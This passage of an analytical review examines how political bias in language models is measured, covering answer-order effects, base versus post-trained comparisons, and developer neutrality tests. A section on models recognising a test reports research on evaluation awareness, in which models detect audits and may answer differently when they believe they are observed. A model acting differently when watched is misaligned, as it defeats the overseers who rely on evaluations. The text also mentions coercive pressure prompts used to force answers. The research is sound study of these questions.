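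### Wording and the order of answers

The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, offers four answers to each of 62 propositions, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It turns the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed its scoring from 372 random sets of answers. A model that always picks "strongly disagree", the first option, scores 0 on the economic scale but +4.36 on the social scale, which is well into the authoritarian range. Agreement is left-wing on half of the 18 economic propositions and right-wing on the other half, so the effects of a constant answer cancel out. The 43 social propositions split 12 to 31, so the effects don't cancel out on that scale.

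To remove this effect, Debevc and colleagues asked the questions with the answers and the answer keys each in both orders, then averaged the results. Such effects can be large. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale in survey questions, average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models tended to choose options later in the list, though other models tend to choose earlier ones. *GYROval* (2026) describes the size of order effects as well established but their direction as disputed, and mentions an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67% of the time. It describes changing the order of the options as the only workable remedy for tests through a commercial interface that returns only text.

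Even when the order was controlled, the rest of the prompt affected scores. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models, each with 300 combinations of language, instructions, introductory text and answer keys. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. That is small compared with the gap between a socialist's score and a free-marketeer's, but it could be as large as the effect of a round of training.

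Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models, shows how a measure of firmness can fail. It chose one of the two "strongly" options on 79% of economic propositions, more often than any other model. Yet only 50% of its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction that the larger models favour, the same as chance. By comparison, 71% of Gemma 3 27B's economic answers pointed to the left. Gemma 3 1B's overall score was close to the centre because its strong answers in both directions cancelled out. It might be called moderate based on that score alone, or the most opinionated of the eight based only on the strength of its answers, but nothing suggests that it responded to the politics of the propositions.

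A model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers can also be more sensitive to wording. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.1 multiplies the logarithm of the odds by ten, so the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The model now looks confident under either wording, but the answer it favors depends on which wording the tester chose. Debevc and colleagues found that lower temperatures made single answers more certain and increased the effect of the prompt, while the total uncertainty stayed about the same. They suspect that post-training has already made the Gemma models overconfident in a similar way. If preference training concentrates a model's answers like this, a test with one fixed wording could greatly exaggerate how firm its views are, and averaging over many wordings would correct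 this.

Barmettler also cites contrary evidence from Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), in which the choice of model explains more than 90% of the variation in political scores and phrasing explains less than 2%. Comparisons between quite different models may therefore hold when the wording changes. But a model's consistent tendency to say yes or no would also count as a difference between models, so the 90% need not reflect political differences. Two stages of the same model may also differ much less than two models from different companies, in which case phrasing would account for a larger share of the difference.

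In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that both prompt phrasing and fine-tuning significantly changed the scores, but fine-tuning on political material did not shift them differently from fine-tuning on neutral text. A change in score after training is therefore weak evidence that the training contained a political preference. To attribute the change to human judgements, researchers would need a control model trained a similar amount on preferences unrelated to politics.

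None of this rules out the left-wing lean that many studies report, but the lean may be smaller than reported. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) used varied prompts and a measure based on political science. It found that models were generally not right-wing, and that the choice of test could exaggerate how far left they were. Some of its prompts also allowed free-text answers, which raises separate questions about forced choice.

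### Models that recognise a test

A thousand short statements that can only be answered "yes" or "no" do not look like an ordinary conversation. If a model treats them as a test, its answers may differ from those it would give a user who wanted to talk about politics.

Models can identify political questionnaires when asked. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models to describe who was probably asking the questions. In 94% of 353 responses, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. But when the prompt began by saying that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI, the share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats than to Republicans changed by no more than five percentage points for any model. This could mean that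 the models ignore who is testing them, but it could equally mean that they had already assumed an academic was asking.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model which guesses correctly when asked about a test afterwards may not have recognised the test while it was answering.

Some models suggest, unprompted, that they may be being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a model playing a sceptical character called a series of questions a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. The questions all came in one conversation, and such remarks became more frequent as it went on. Putting each political statement in a new conversation removes the clue of repeated questions, but the format of the statements can still give the test away.

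The effect of recognising a test on a model's answers is better documented for personality than for politics. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes work in which models gave themselves favourable traits on personality tests, with more extraversion and less neuroticism. People broadly agree that being less neurotic is more flattering, but the flattering answer on taxes or abortion depends on who is listening, so recognising a test would not by itself push a model to one political side.

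For comparisons between stages of training, the main question is whether a model's recognition of tests changes between them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition in six models by training a probe to distinguish real user conversations from standard benchmark questions using the model's internal activity. In every model, the probe did better than chance on at least one layer. Benchmark questions also differ from everyday chats in style, so the probe may partly detect style rather than a belief about being tested.

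Heidari and colleagues tracked the signal through training in two Olmo 3 models. It was present in the base models, became clearer after SFT and stayed about the same through DPO. Explicit remarks about being tested followed a similar pattern but remained rare. In the 7B model, a judge model detected at least a weak sign of them in 0.5% of answers from the base model, 3.7% after SFT and 2.5% after DPO.

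Comparing a base model with a finished assistant could therefore detect a change in how the model treats questionnaires as well as any change in its political answers. Comparing the model just before and just after preference training reduces that risk, since recognition changes little between those two points. Some risk remains because preference training may increase how much recognition affects what a model writes, even if the model recognises no more tests than before. When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the internal signal, the models more often commented that they were being tested, and this effect grew with each stage of training.

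## Do trained models give more one-sided answers than their base models?

To find out whether training made a model more opinionated, researchers have to test it before and after. In an early large-scale attempt, Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions covered subjects from abortion to automation. Thousands of Americans had answered them too, so the researchers could compare the models with the US public as a whole and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and Mormons.

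Santurkar and colleagues class four of the nine models as base models and five as tuned on human feedback, a label that covers supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. The base and tuned models aren't exact pairs. For example, OpenAI's davinci is a base model and text-davinci-003 is a later, tuned model, but the comparison doesn't establish that text-davinci-003 was built from davinci. The companies had published incomplete descriptions of their models, and Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that one of the AI21 models they class as base may have had some instruction training.

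Their score for how well a model matches a group uses the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a question has four answers in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", numbered 1 to 4. The distance is the least amount of moving that turns the model's probabilities into the group's, counting each step along the scale. If everyone in the group says "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is at distance 1, and one that always says "not at all" is at distance 3. The score for one question is

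score = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 means that the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the group's.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
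| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The trained model, text-davinci-003, matches every group less well than the base model, davinci, including liberals. But the score fell about twice as far for very conservative people as for liberals. davinci matches these two groups almost equally well, while text-davinci-003 scores 0.060 higher for liberals than for very conservative people.

The trained model's near-certain answers include an approval rating of over 99% for Joe Biden, although it sided with conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues also measured how often the group a model matches best overall is also its best match on a single topic. Averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion, this happened on 56% of topics for the base model, davinci, and 58% for the trained model, text-davinci-003. The trained model therefore gave much firmer answers but was hardly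 more consistent in which groups it agreed with.

### What a lower score can mean

The fall in the scores is weaker evidence of a political shift than it looks. Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four ordered answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth.

| Model's answers | Distance from people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same split as people | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25% on each answer | 0.5 | 0.83 |
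| Always the second answer | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always the first answer | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The model that always gives the most popular answer gets the lowest score in the table, well below the score of a model that answers at random. If training turns an undecided base model into one that reliably gives the most popular answer, its score falls from 0.83 to 0.67. A score can therefore fall simply because the model's answers have become concentrated on one option.

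Santurkar and colleagues noticed this and ran a second comparison. They exaggerated each group's answers so that the most common one dominated, then checked which models matched the result. text-davinci-003 came close to the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates. In their reading, the model had reduced a variety of liberal opinions to one, and a researcher who looked only at the most popular answers would have called it highly representative of Democrats.

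The gap between two groups' scores is a better guide to lean. A second group with the opposite opinions would split 10/20/30/40. A model that answers at random scores 0.83 with both groups, so the gap is zero. A model that always picks the first answer scores 0.67 with the first group and 0.33 with the second, and one that copies the first group exactly scores 1.00 and 0.67. Both gaps are 0.33, although one model's answers are far more concentrated than the other's. The gap isn't a perfect measure, because sharpening a slight lean also widens it. But davinci's scores for liberals and very conservative people differed by only 0.002, so it had little overall lean to sharpen, unless its leans on individual questions cancelled out.

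Two other pairs in the same data suggest that a loss of fit and a change of side can occur separately. Between OpenAI's small base model ada and text-ada-001, the scores for all five ideological groups fell by 0.10 to 0.12, a large loss of fit, but the gap between the very conservative and the very liberal hardly changed (0.020 before, 0.014 after). Between AI21's j1-grande and its trained successor, there was a small change of side with little loss of fit. The score for very conservative people fell from 0.805 to 0.778, while the score for very liberal people stayed at about 0.78.

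OpenAI's trained models best matched liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the crowd workers described in an earlier OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. The researchers do not conclude that the workers' opinions passed into the models, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial products.

### Taking sides between countries

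Open models allow a cleaner comparison because some developers release both the base model and the assistant they made from it. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven such pairs, each from a different company: Mistral from France, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China. All are small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

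The test presents conflicts between two countries, such as one in which a military aircraft enters foreign airspace and the other side shoots it down. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably, A or B. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios and filled them with 28 pairs of countries. They averaged the results over both orders of the two names and varied which country was the aggressor. They also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should reverse its answer, unlike one that just tends to pick the letter A. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed, but a looser filter that kept 75 scenarios didn't change the direction of the effects.

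Post-training made most of the models treat countries much less equally. In every family except GLM, the spread in preference across countries was between 2.4 and 8.9 percentage points for the base model and between 7.7 and 33.6 for the trained one. Qwen's spread rose from 3.9 to 30.3 points, while GLM's fell from 19.9 to 3.8. Bladon and Bent suspect, but couldn't verify, that GLM's "base" version had already been trained on instruction data, and they exclude GLM from their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

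The score for a model's view of China is in log-odds. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Chinese model | Base | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

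All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. So six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's country. With only seven models, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight if each direction were a coin toss. Without GLM, whose starting point is doubtful, the count is five of six, which chance would produce about one time in five. A second test that also uses the size of the changes gives a lower p-value of 0.032, but Qwen contributes heavily to that result.

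If training only made a model more decisive, it would multiply all its log-odds by the same number. That could turn a slight preference against China into a strong one, but never into a preference for China. Every base model except GLM started slightly against China, and the Western models moved further against it with training. Mistral, for example, went from −0.73 to −2.77, the same change as multiplying by 3.8. Extra decisiveness could explain much of the Western models' shift without any new opinion about China. It can't explain the shift in Qwen, which changed sides. Baichuan also crossed zero, but its final score is too close to neutral to be strong evidence.

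Qwen is therefore the strongest case in the study, and the other evidence supports it well. According to Bladon and Bent, Alibaba trained the base model mainly on Chinese text, yet the base model did not favour China. The trained model's preference for China was as strong in disputes over trade or airspace as in those over sovereignty and technology. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured another called Bretherland. When Qwen was told to answer as neutrally as possible, a little over half of the preference remained.

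The evidence from some other models is less secure because of how they begin a reply. Bladon and Bent measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with A and with B. In English, these two letters had a combined probability of only 0.0004 in the Mistral base model and 0.09 in the trained version, so both Mistral scores reflect a small share of the model's possible replies. GLM's trained version always began with a line break, and Yi's often began with a bracket. Supplying these characters in advance solved the problem and reversed the apparent direction of Yi's shift. Post-training routinely changes formatting, so a comparison that doesn't account for this can make a change in formatting look like a change in opinion.

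Bladon and Bent also let the trained models reason for a sentence or two before choosing. For six of the seven, the preference kept its sign but changed a great deal in size. Qwen's fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and GLM's went from −0.10 to −2.47. On the forced-choice test, post-training seems to have made GLM almost neutral, but after some reasoning GLM looks clearly opposed to China. The base models did not take this version of the test, so it can't show how much of the difference came from training.

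The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training, or tell a deliberate choice by the developer from a side effect of training for something else. They also can't rule out that base models have preferences that this kind of question doesn't reveal. Post-training doesn't necessarily produce a lean. In the controlled experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), most models trained on balanced opinions still had no strong preference for either side.

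### Left and right

A model's preference between countries is weak evidence of its views on taxes or abortion. On domestic politics, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier research, mostly American, found that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models.

*Only a Little to the Left* agrees with that summary. It compares base and trained versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral on 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes. Each statement appears in its original wording, in a reworded version, and in a version that takes the opposite political side. Pairing these three versions with ten introductions gives 30 prompts per statement, and each model answers every prompt three times.

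The study first calculates a model's net agreement with each side, which is the share of answers that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree. The political score is then

score = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

and runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. A model that agrees with everything scores zero.

In all three families, the trained models were to the left of their base models, which had overall scores close to zero. Even the most left-wing models were only about halfway from zero to the left end of the scale. GPT-4 was near the centre while the older GPT-3.5 was clearly on the left, so newer assistants are not necessarily more one-sided. OpenAI has not made the base versions of these two models available, so their scores can't show what training did to either.

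A base model's score of zero could mean that the model has no lean or that it changes sides depending on the wording of the prompt. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond". A researcher who used only the second wording would report that training had moved the model a long way to the left, but one who used only the first would find a much smaller change. The trained models, except GPT-3.5, varied less. In that sense they had become more opinionated, even where their average score moved only a little.

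Nine of the ten introductions let the model answer in its own words. The tenth asked for a number from 1 to 5 and shifted the scores inconsistently. It moved the trained Falcon 7B to the right but gave the trained Llama 2 13B its most left-wing score. The leftward pattern therefore comes mostly from free answers, which a classifier interpreted. Researchers discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier had low confidence in its interpretation, and they discarded more from base models than from trained ones.

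A model's answers can also become firmer without clearly shifting to one side. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the spread of Llama 3.1 70B's "yes" probabilities across policy questions rose from 9 to 41 points after post-training, while their average fell only from 55% to 50%.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) examined the open model OLMo on issues from 32 US Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation between the model's leanings and the stances in its post-training data. But only 15 of the cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning data, and only 10 had any in the preference data, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

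### One stage at a time

To separate the effects of preference training and supervised fine-tuning, researchers need versions of the same model saved between training stages. The developers of OLMo 3 have published such versions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested four of them: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training with DPO, and the final assistant. The last training stage, which produced the final assistant, used mostly mathematics and programming.

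The questions were 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as one saying that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Ceron and colleagues used six versions of each statement, including a negated one and one with the meaning reversed, and combined them with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 per statement. They measured a model's stance on a policy as its average answer, from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support. A model that switches between support and opposition scores near zero.

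All four versions of OLMo 3 took the same side in each of eight policy areas, and only the strength of their stances varied. They supported a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed strict limits on migration. The base model already had a statistically significant stance in six of the eight areas. This is evidence against the idea that post-training creates a model's political views, at least in this family.

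It also seems to conflict with the neutral base models in *Only a Little to the Left*. The two studies tested different models, and their tests also differ in precision. Ceron and colleagues collected 24 times as many answers per statement, which makes a faint lean much easier to tell from the effects of wording. They also report stances separately for each policy area, whereas opposite leans can cancel out in a single economic or cultural score. A base model's weak lean can therefore look like zero in a smaller test.

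A model may show a stronger stance after training because it became more committed to the policy or because it became better at answering questions. Ceron and colleagues note that base models often fail to follow the instructions, and inconsistent answers move the measured stance towards zero even if the underlying lean is the same. They also correlate the models' stances with those in the training data and find values of 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. These correlations can't show how much training strengthened the stances, because doubling every stance would leave a correlation unchanged.

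In an older paper, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained the models themselves, so the data at each stage are known. They started with three Pythia models and Llama-7B, and used about 100,000 examples from a public data set in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They first trained the models to imitate the chosen answers. They then trained one version of each model further with DPO and another with reinforcement learning against a reward model that picked the preferred answer 69% of the time.

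At each stage, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed, yes or no, with 1,152 statements expressing a stereotype, which covered 24 demographic groups and 16 topics in three wordings each. Agreement rose from under 40% before training to over 80% at the end with both methods, and most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues use "RLHF" for the whole sequence, so a reader of their abstract could easily attribute the increase to preference training, although most of it happened earlier. Human judgements may still have contributed, since the fine-tuning examples were the answers that people had preferred.

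These scores are weak evidence that the models came to hold stereotypes. Agreeing with a statement always counted as stereotyping, so a tendency to say yes could produce the same result. Another test in the same paper makes this explanation more likely. The models were asked whether each of 983 immoral acts was against human morality, so the correct answer was always "yes". The average share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with reinforcement learning and to 40.3% with DPO. Li and colleagues count this as an ethical improvement and the stereotype result as a deterioration, but saying yes more often would produce both. This may not explain everything, because the moral answers kept improving after supervised fine-tuning, while most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes had already happened by then.

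They similarly suggest that training on preferences for helpful answers made the models more inclined to agree with users. But the prompts presented each stereotype as "a statement" and did not mention the user's opinion, so the experiment can't show whether the models were agreeing with the user or with whatever the question contained.

Later research on newer models mostly finds the opposite for openly stated bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews this work and reports that instruction-tuned models often show less explicit social bias than base models, and that some now favour women and Black applicants in hiring tests while disadvantaging applicants with disabilities. Bias measured indirectly is more persistent. Models that showed little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race showed much more when the person wrote in African American English, particularly if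 the models had been tuned on human feedback. The review also describes an experiment in which further preference training reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias in place. Yes-or-no questions about stereotypes measure only explicit bias, and statements about abortion or taxes make what is being tested just as obvious.

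## Do the views remain when the model can answer freely?

People who talk to an assistant about politics usually ask an open question or want help with an essay, so the model can argue both sides, qualify what it writes or decline. A political lean that appears when the model must pick one of four answers may shrink when it can answer freely, and preference training may affect the two kinds of answer differently.

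### What happens without a forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how much language models' results on the Political Compass Test depend on forcing them to choose an answer. They found 12 earlier works that had given the test to language models, and 10 of them used prompts that pushed the model to choose exactly one of the four answers. They then gave ten assistants the 62 propositions and the four answers without that push. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models never made a valid choice. A version of Mistral 7B made valid choices most often, on 76% of propositions.

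The researchers also read 100 of the answers that made no valid choice. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Of the 100, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and 6 were refusals. The model therefore argued for one side in at least 17 answers where it also said it could not express an opinion.

Testers often pressure models that don't choose an answer, and the results depend on the kind of pressure. The harshest prompt in the study claimed that the asker would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. Both versions of GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers. The Llama 2 models chose an option when simply told to, but mostly stopped doing so when the prompt mentioned such consequences.

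In a final experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the list of answers and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write, for example, a blog post with their opinion of a proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. On the economic scale, about two-thirds of these reversals moved the model to the right.

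That rightward shift is based on very few propositions. The published percentages and totals imply that 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 reversals and 7 of Mistral's 10 were to the right. If both directions were equally likely, at least 7 of 10 reversals would be to the right about 17% of the time. A simpler explanation for the shift is that the models reject more propositions of every kind when they answer in free text. If a model had agreed mainly with left-wing propositions, most of its reversals would then move it to the right. The experiment is good evidence that the format changes the answers, but weak evidence that free text is more right-wing.

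The writing prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, so a balanced answer still counted as a failure. Small changes in these prompts reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10, slightly fewer than with the list. In 2026, Debevc and colleagues compared three ways of eliciting answers from newer models and report that the choice of method can still change a model's position.

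### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its post-trained version, without requiring either to take a stance. Meta post-trained the model over several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for further training) and DPO. The 84 prompts were unfinished sentences. Some concerned contested issues ("Abortion access in America should be..."), others concerned history or science, and some had nothing obvious to do with politics ("The best way to cook a steak is...").

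The base model often completed the political sentences by taking a side, though not always the same one. It called abortion access a right, Medicare for All a disaster for the American people, and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The trained model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments for and against. According to Tam, it answered all 84 prompts neutrally and with several perspectives. That judgement rests on her own reading, since she describes no systematic grading of the answers.

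Tam also measured the two models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes while processing text. She trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the trained model's activity at layer 18 of 32 as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe's partisan score is a weighted sum of the layer's 4,096 numbers, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scores the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time.

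Tam then computed this score for each of the 84 prompts. The scores describe the model's internal state after it processes the prompt, not the answer it then writes.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range exaggerates the change because it depends on two extreme prompts. One, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, lies almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the trained model's, so that prompt alone does not explain the narrowing.

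A more serious problem is that the probe learned its partisan direction from the trained model, so Tam warns that the base model's scores may have no partisan meaning. Her other measurements suggest that the trained model's internal states vary less in general, which would narrow scores along many directions, including some unrelated to politics. Repeating the comparison along random directions would test this, and fitting a second probe to the base model would show whether that model's own partisan signal shrinks too.

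The evidence about general variety comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each feature from the texts that activate it most. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, and up to 64 can be active at once. Across the 84 prompts, the base model used 706 different features and the trained model used 244.

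Tam identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. In the base model, some of them were occasionally active. A feature associated with social justice responded to the abortion prompt, but also to prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car. In the trained model, all five were at zero on every prompt, and Tam stresses that training did more than weaken them. But this type of autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a political feature that fell from 60th to 65th place would also show as zero.

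The trained model's average score, 0.169, is on the Republican side even though its answers do not read as right-wing. Tam traces about two-thirds of that figure to a constant that the autoencoder learned from the tweets. A single feature, which responds to numbered points, citations and a formal investigative style, accounts for most of the features' contribution. Eighteen of the 20 tweets she examined for that feature came from Republicans. A score trained to separate parties can thus reflect the layout of a text. The same caution applies to the finding in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) that model-written text resembles the language of Democratic members of Congress more than that of Republicans.

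Finally, Tam added individual features to the models' internal activity as they wrote. When she strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the trained model kept describing their intended purpose. She concludes that training cut the causal link between partisan representations and the text. That is too strong, because in earlier work she had pushed the same trained model along the whole partisan direction and got partisan text, including reversed stances. At the same nominal strength, the anti-Biden feature moves the score by only about 1.5, compared with 12 for the whole direction. A safer conclusion is that training made the model much harder to push towards partisan text.

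### Is the left lean a product of the format?

Many studies find that assistants lean left, and Tam argues that her result is compatible with theirs. A model that can only agree or disagree that government should regulate corporations more has to pick one, even if it would otherwise have listed arguments for each position. Its choice depends on how the question is framed and on training that may have had other aims. If these forced answers happen to match progressive positions, the test will show a left lean that may never appear in open conversation.

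Rozado (2025), who had used such tests himself, raised a similar objection in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. He argues that political questionnaires have their own calibration biases, and that people do not normally ask these systems to choose from a fixed list of answers.

Defenders of fixed-answer questionnaires argue that the results are consistent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Political Compass Test with an earlier finding, also by Rozado, that models lean in the same direction across many questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel likewise found that all six of their models leaned left on three instruments. The lean is therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one questionnaire. But this consistency does not answer Tam's objection, because questionnaires that all force a choice could all produce the same artefact.

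Free-text answers are better evidence. In *Only a Little to the Left*, the leftward shift after training came mostly from such answers. The paper's prompts gave the model a political statement to respond to, which invites a stance more strongly than an unfinished sentence does. Even so, fixed answer choices cannot fully explain the lean.

Forced answers can also matter in practice, because people ask assistants to make decisions, such as ranking five budget proposals or filling in a form. If the model nearly always chooses the progressive option in such cases, writing balanced essays on the same subjects does not remove that bias. Tam's argument limits the situations to which a forced-choice result applies, but does not invalidate the result.

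Her explanation is also untested on Llama 3.1, the model she studied, because she did not give it a forced-choice questionnaire on the subjects of her 84 prompts. That experiment would take little effort, but it would need to test both versions of the model in both formats. It might well show that training made the forced answers firmer and the free answers milder.

Her comparison points against the 2022 claim, since post-training made free text less one-sided. But a base model continues a text rather than answering a user. "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." reads like the start of the foundation's own website, and the base model completed it in the same voice. Its advocacy is closer to imitation than to an opinion that training later removed. The comparison also covers fine-tuning and DPO together, in one small model, so it can't show which of them led the model to list views.

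*IssueBench* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use than tests built on unfinished sentences. It combines 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to produce about 2.49 million prompts. It defines an issue bias as a consistent tendency to take the same stance on an issue across such requests.

### How developers grade balance

In July 2025 the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. Two large developers published their tests in autumn 2025.

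OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

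GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, grades every answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports an improvement of about 30% in its GPT-5 models. The reference answers, which were written to illustrate objectivity, also score above 0.

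These scores don't measure political direction, so an answer that is too conservative can get the same grade as one that is too liberal. When bias appeared, the most common faults were stating an opinion as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's slant. So the model still expresses opinions in free text, mainly in reply to emotionally charged questions.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show any sign of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, up to one in ten of those political responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

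Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The requests in each pair ask for the same help from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay on healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the tested model engages with both requests in similar depth and with similar evidence, whether its answers acknowledge opposing views, and whether it refuses.

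On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its app, which gives standing instructions to be balanced, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result.

To check the grading, Anthropic had other models grade a subsample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs for even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. High agreement is easier to reach when most pairs pass, since two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Graders could also agree because they miss the same problems.

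The test mostly measures whether a model will argue for either side when asked, because only some of the requests are for an opinion. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control, score 100%, and still give a liberal answer whenever someone asks what it thinks.

Anthropic also trains its models to behave this way. Since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of traits, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A balanced answer from such a model may be the result of deliberate post-training, and if an older model doesn't give one, that may only be because nobody trained it to.

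In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall objects to both tests because the companies use their own models to judge what counts as biased. A model that learned a slant from its data may fail to detect that slant in an answer, and the public has little reason to trust a company's grades for its own product. He adds that models' ratings of political bias often differ from ordinary Americans' ratings. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with these companies.

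### How balanced prose can favour a side

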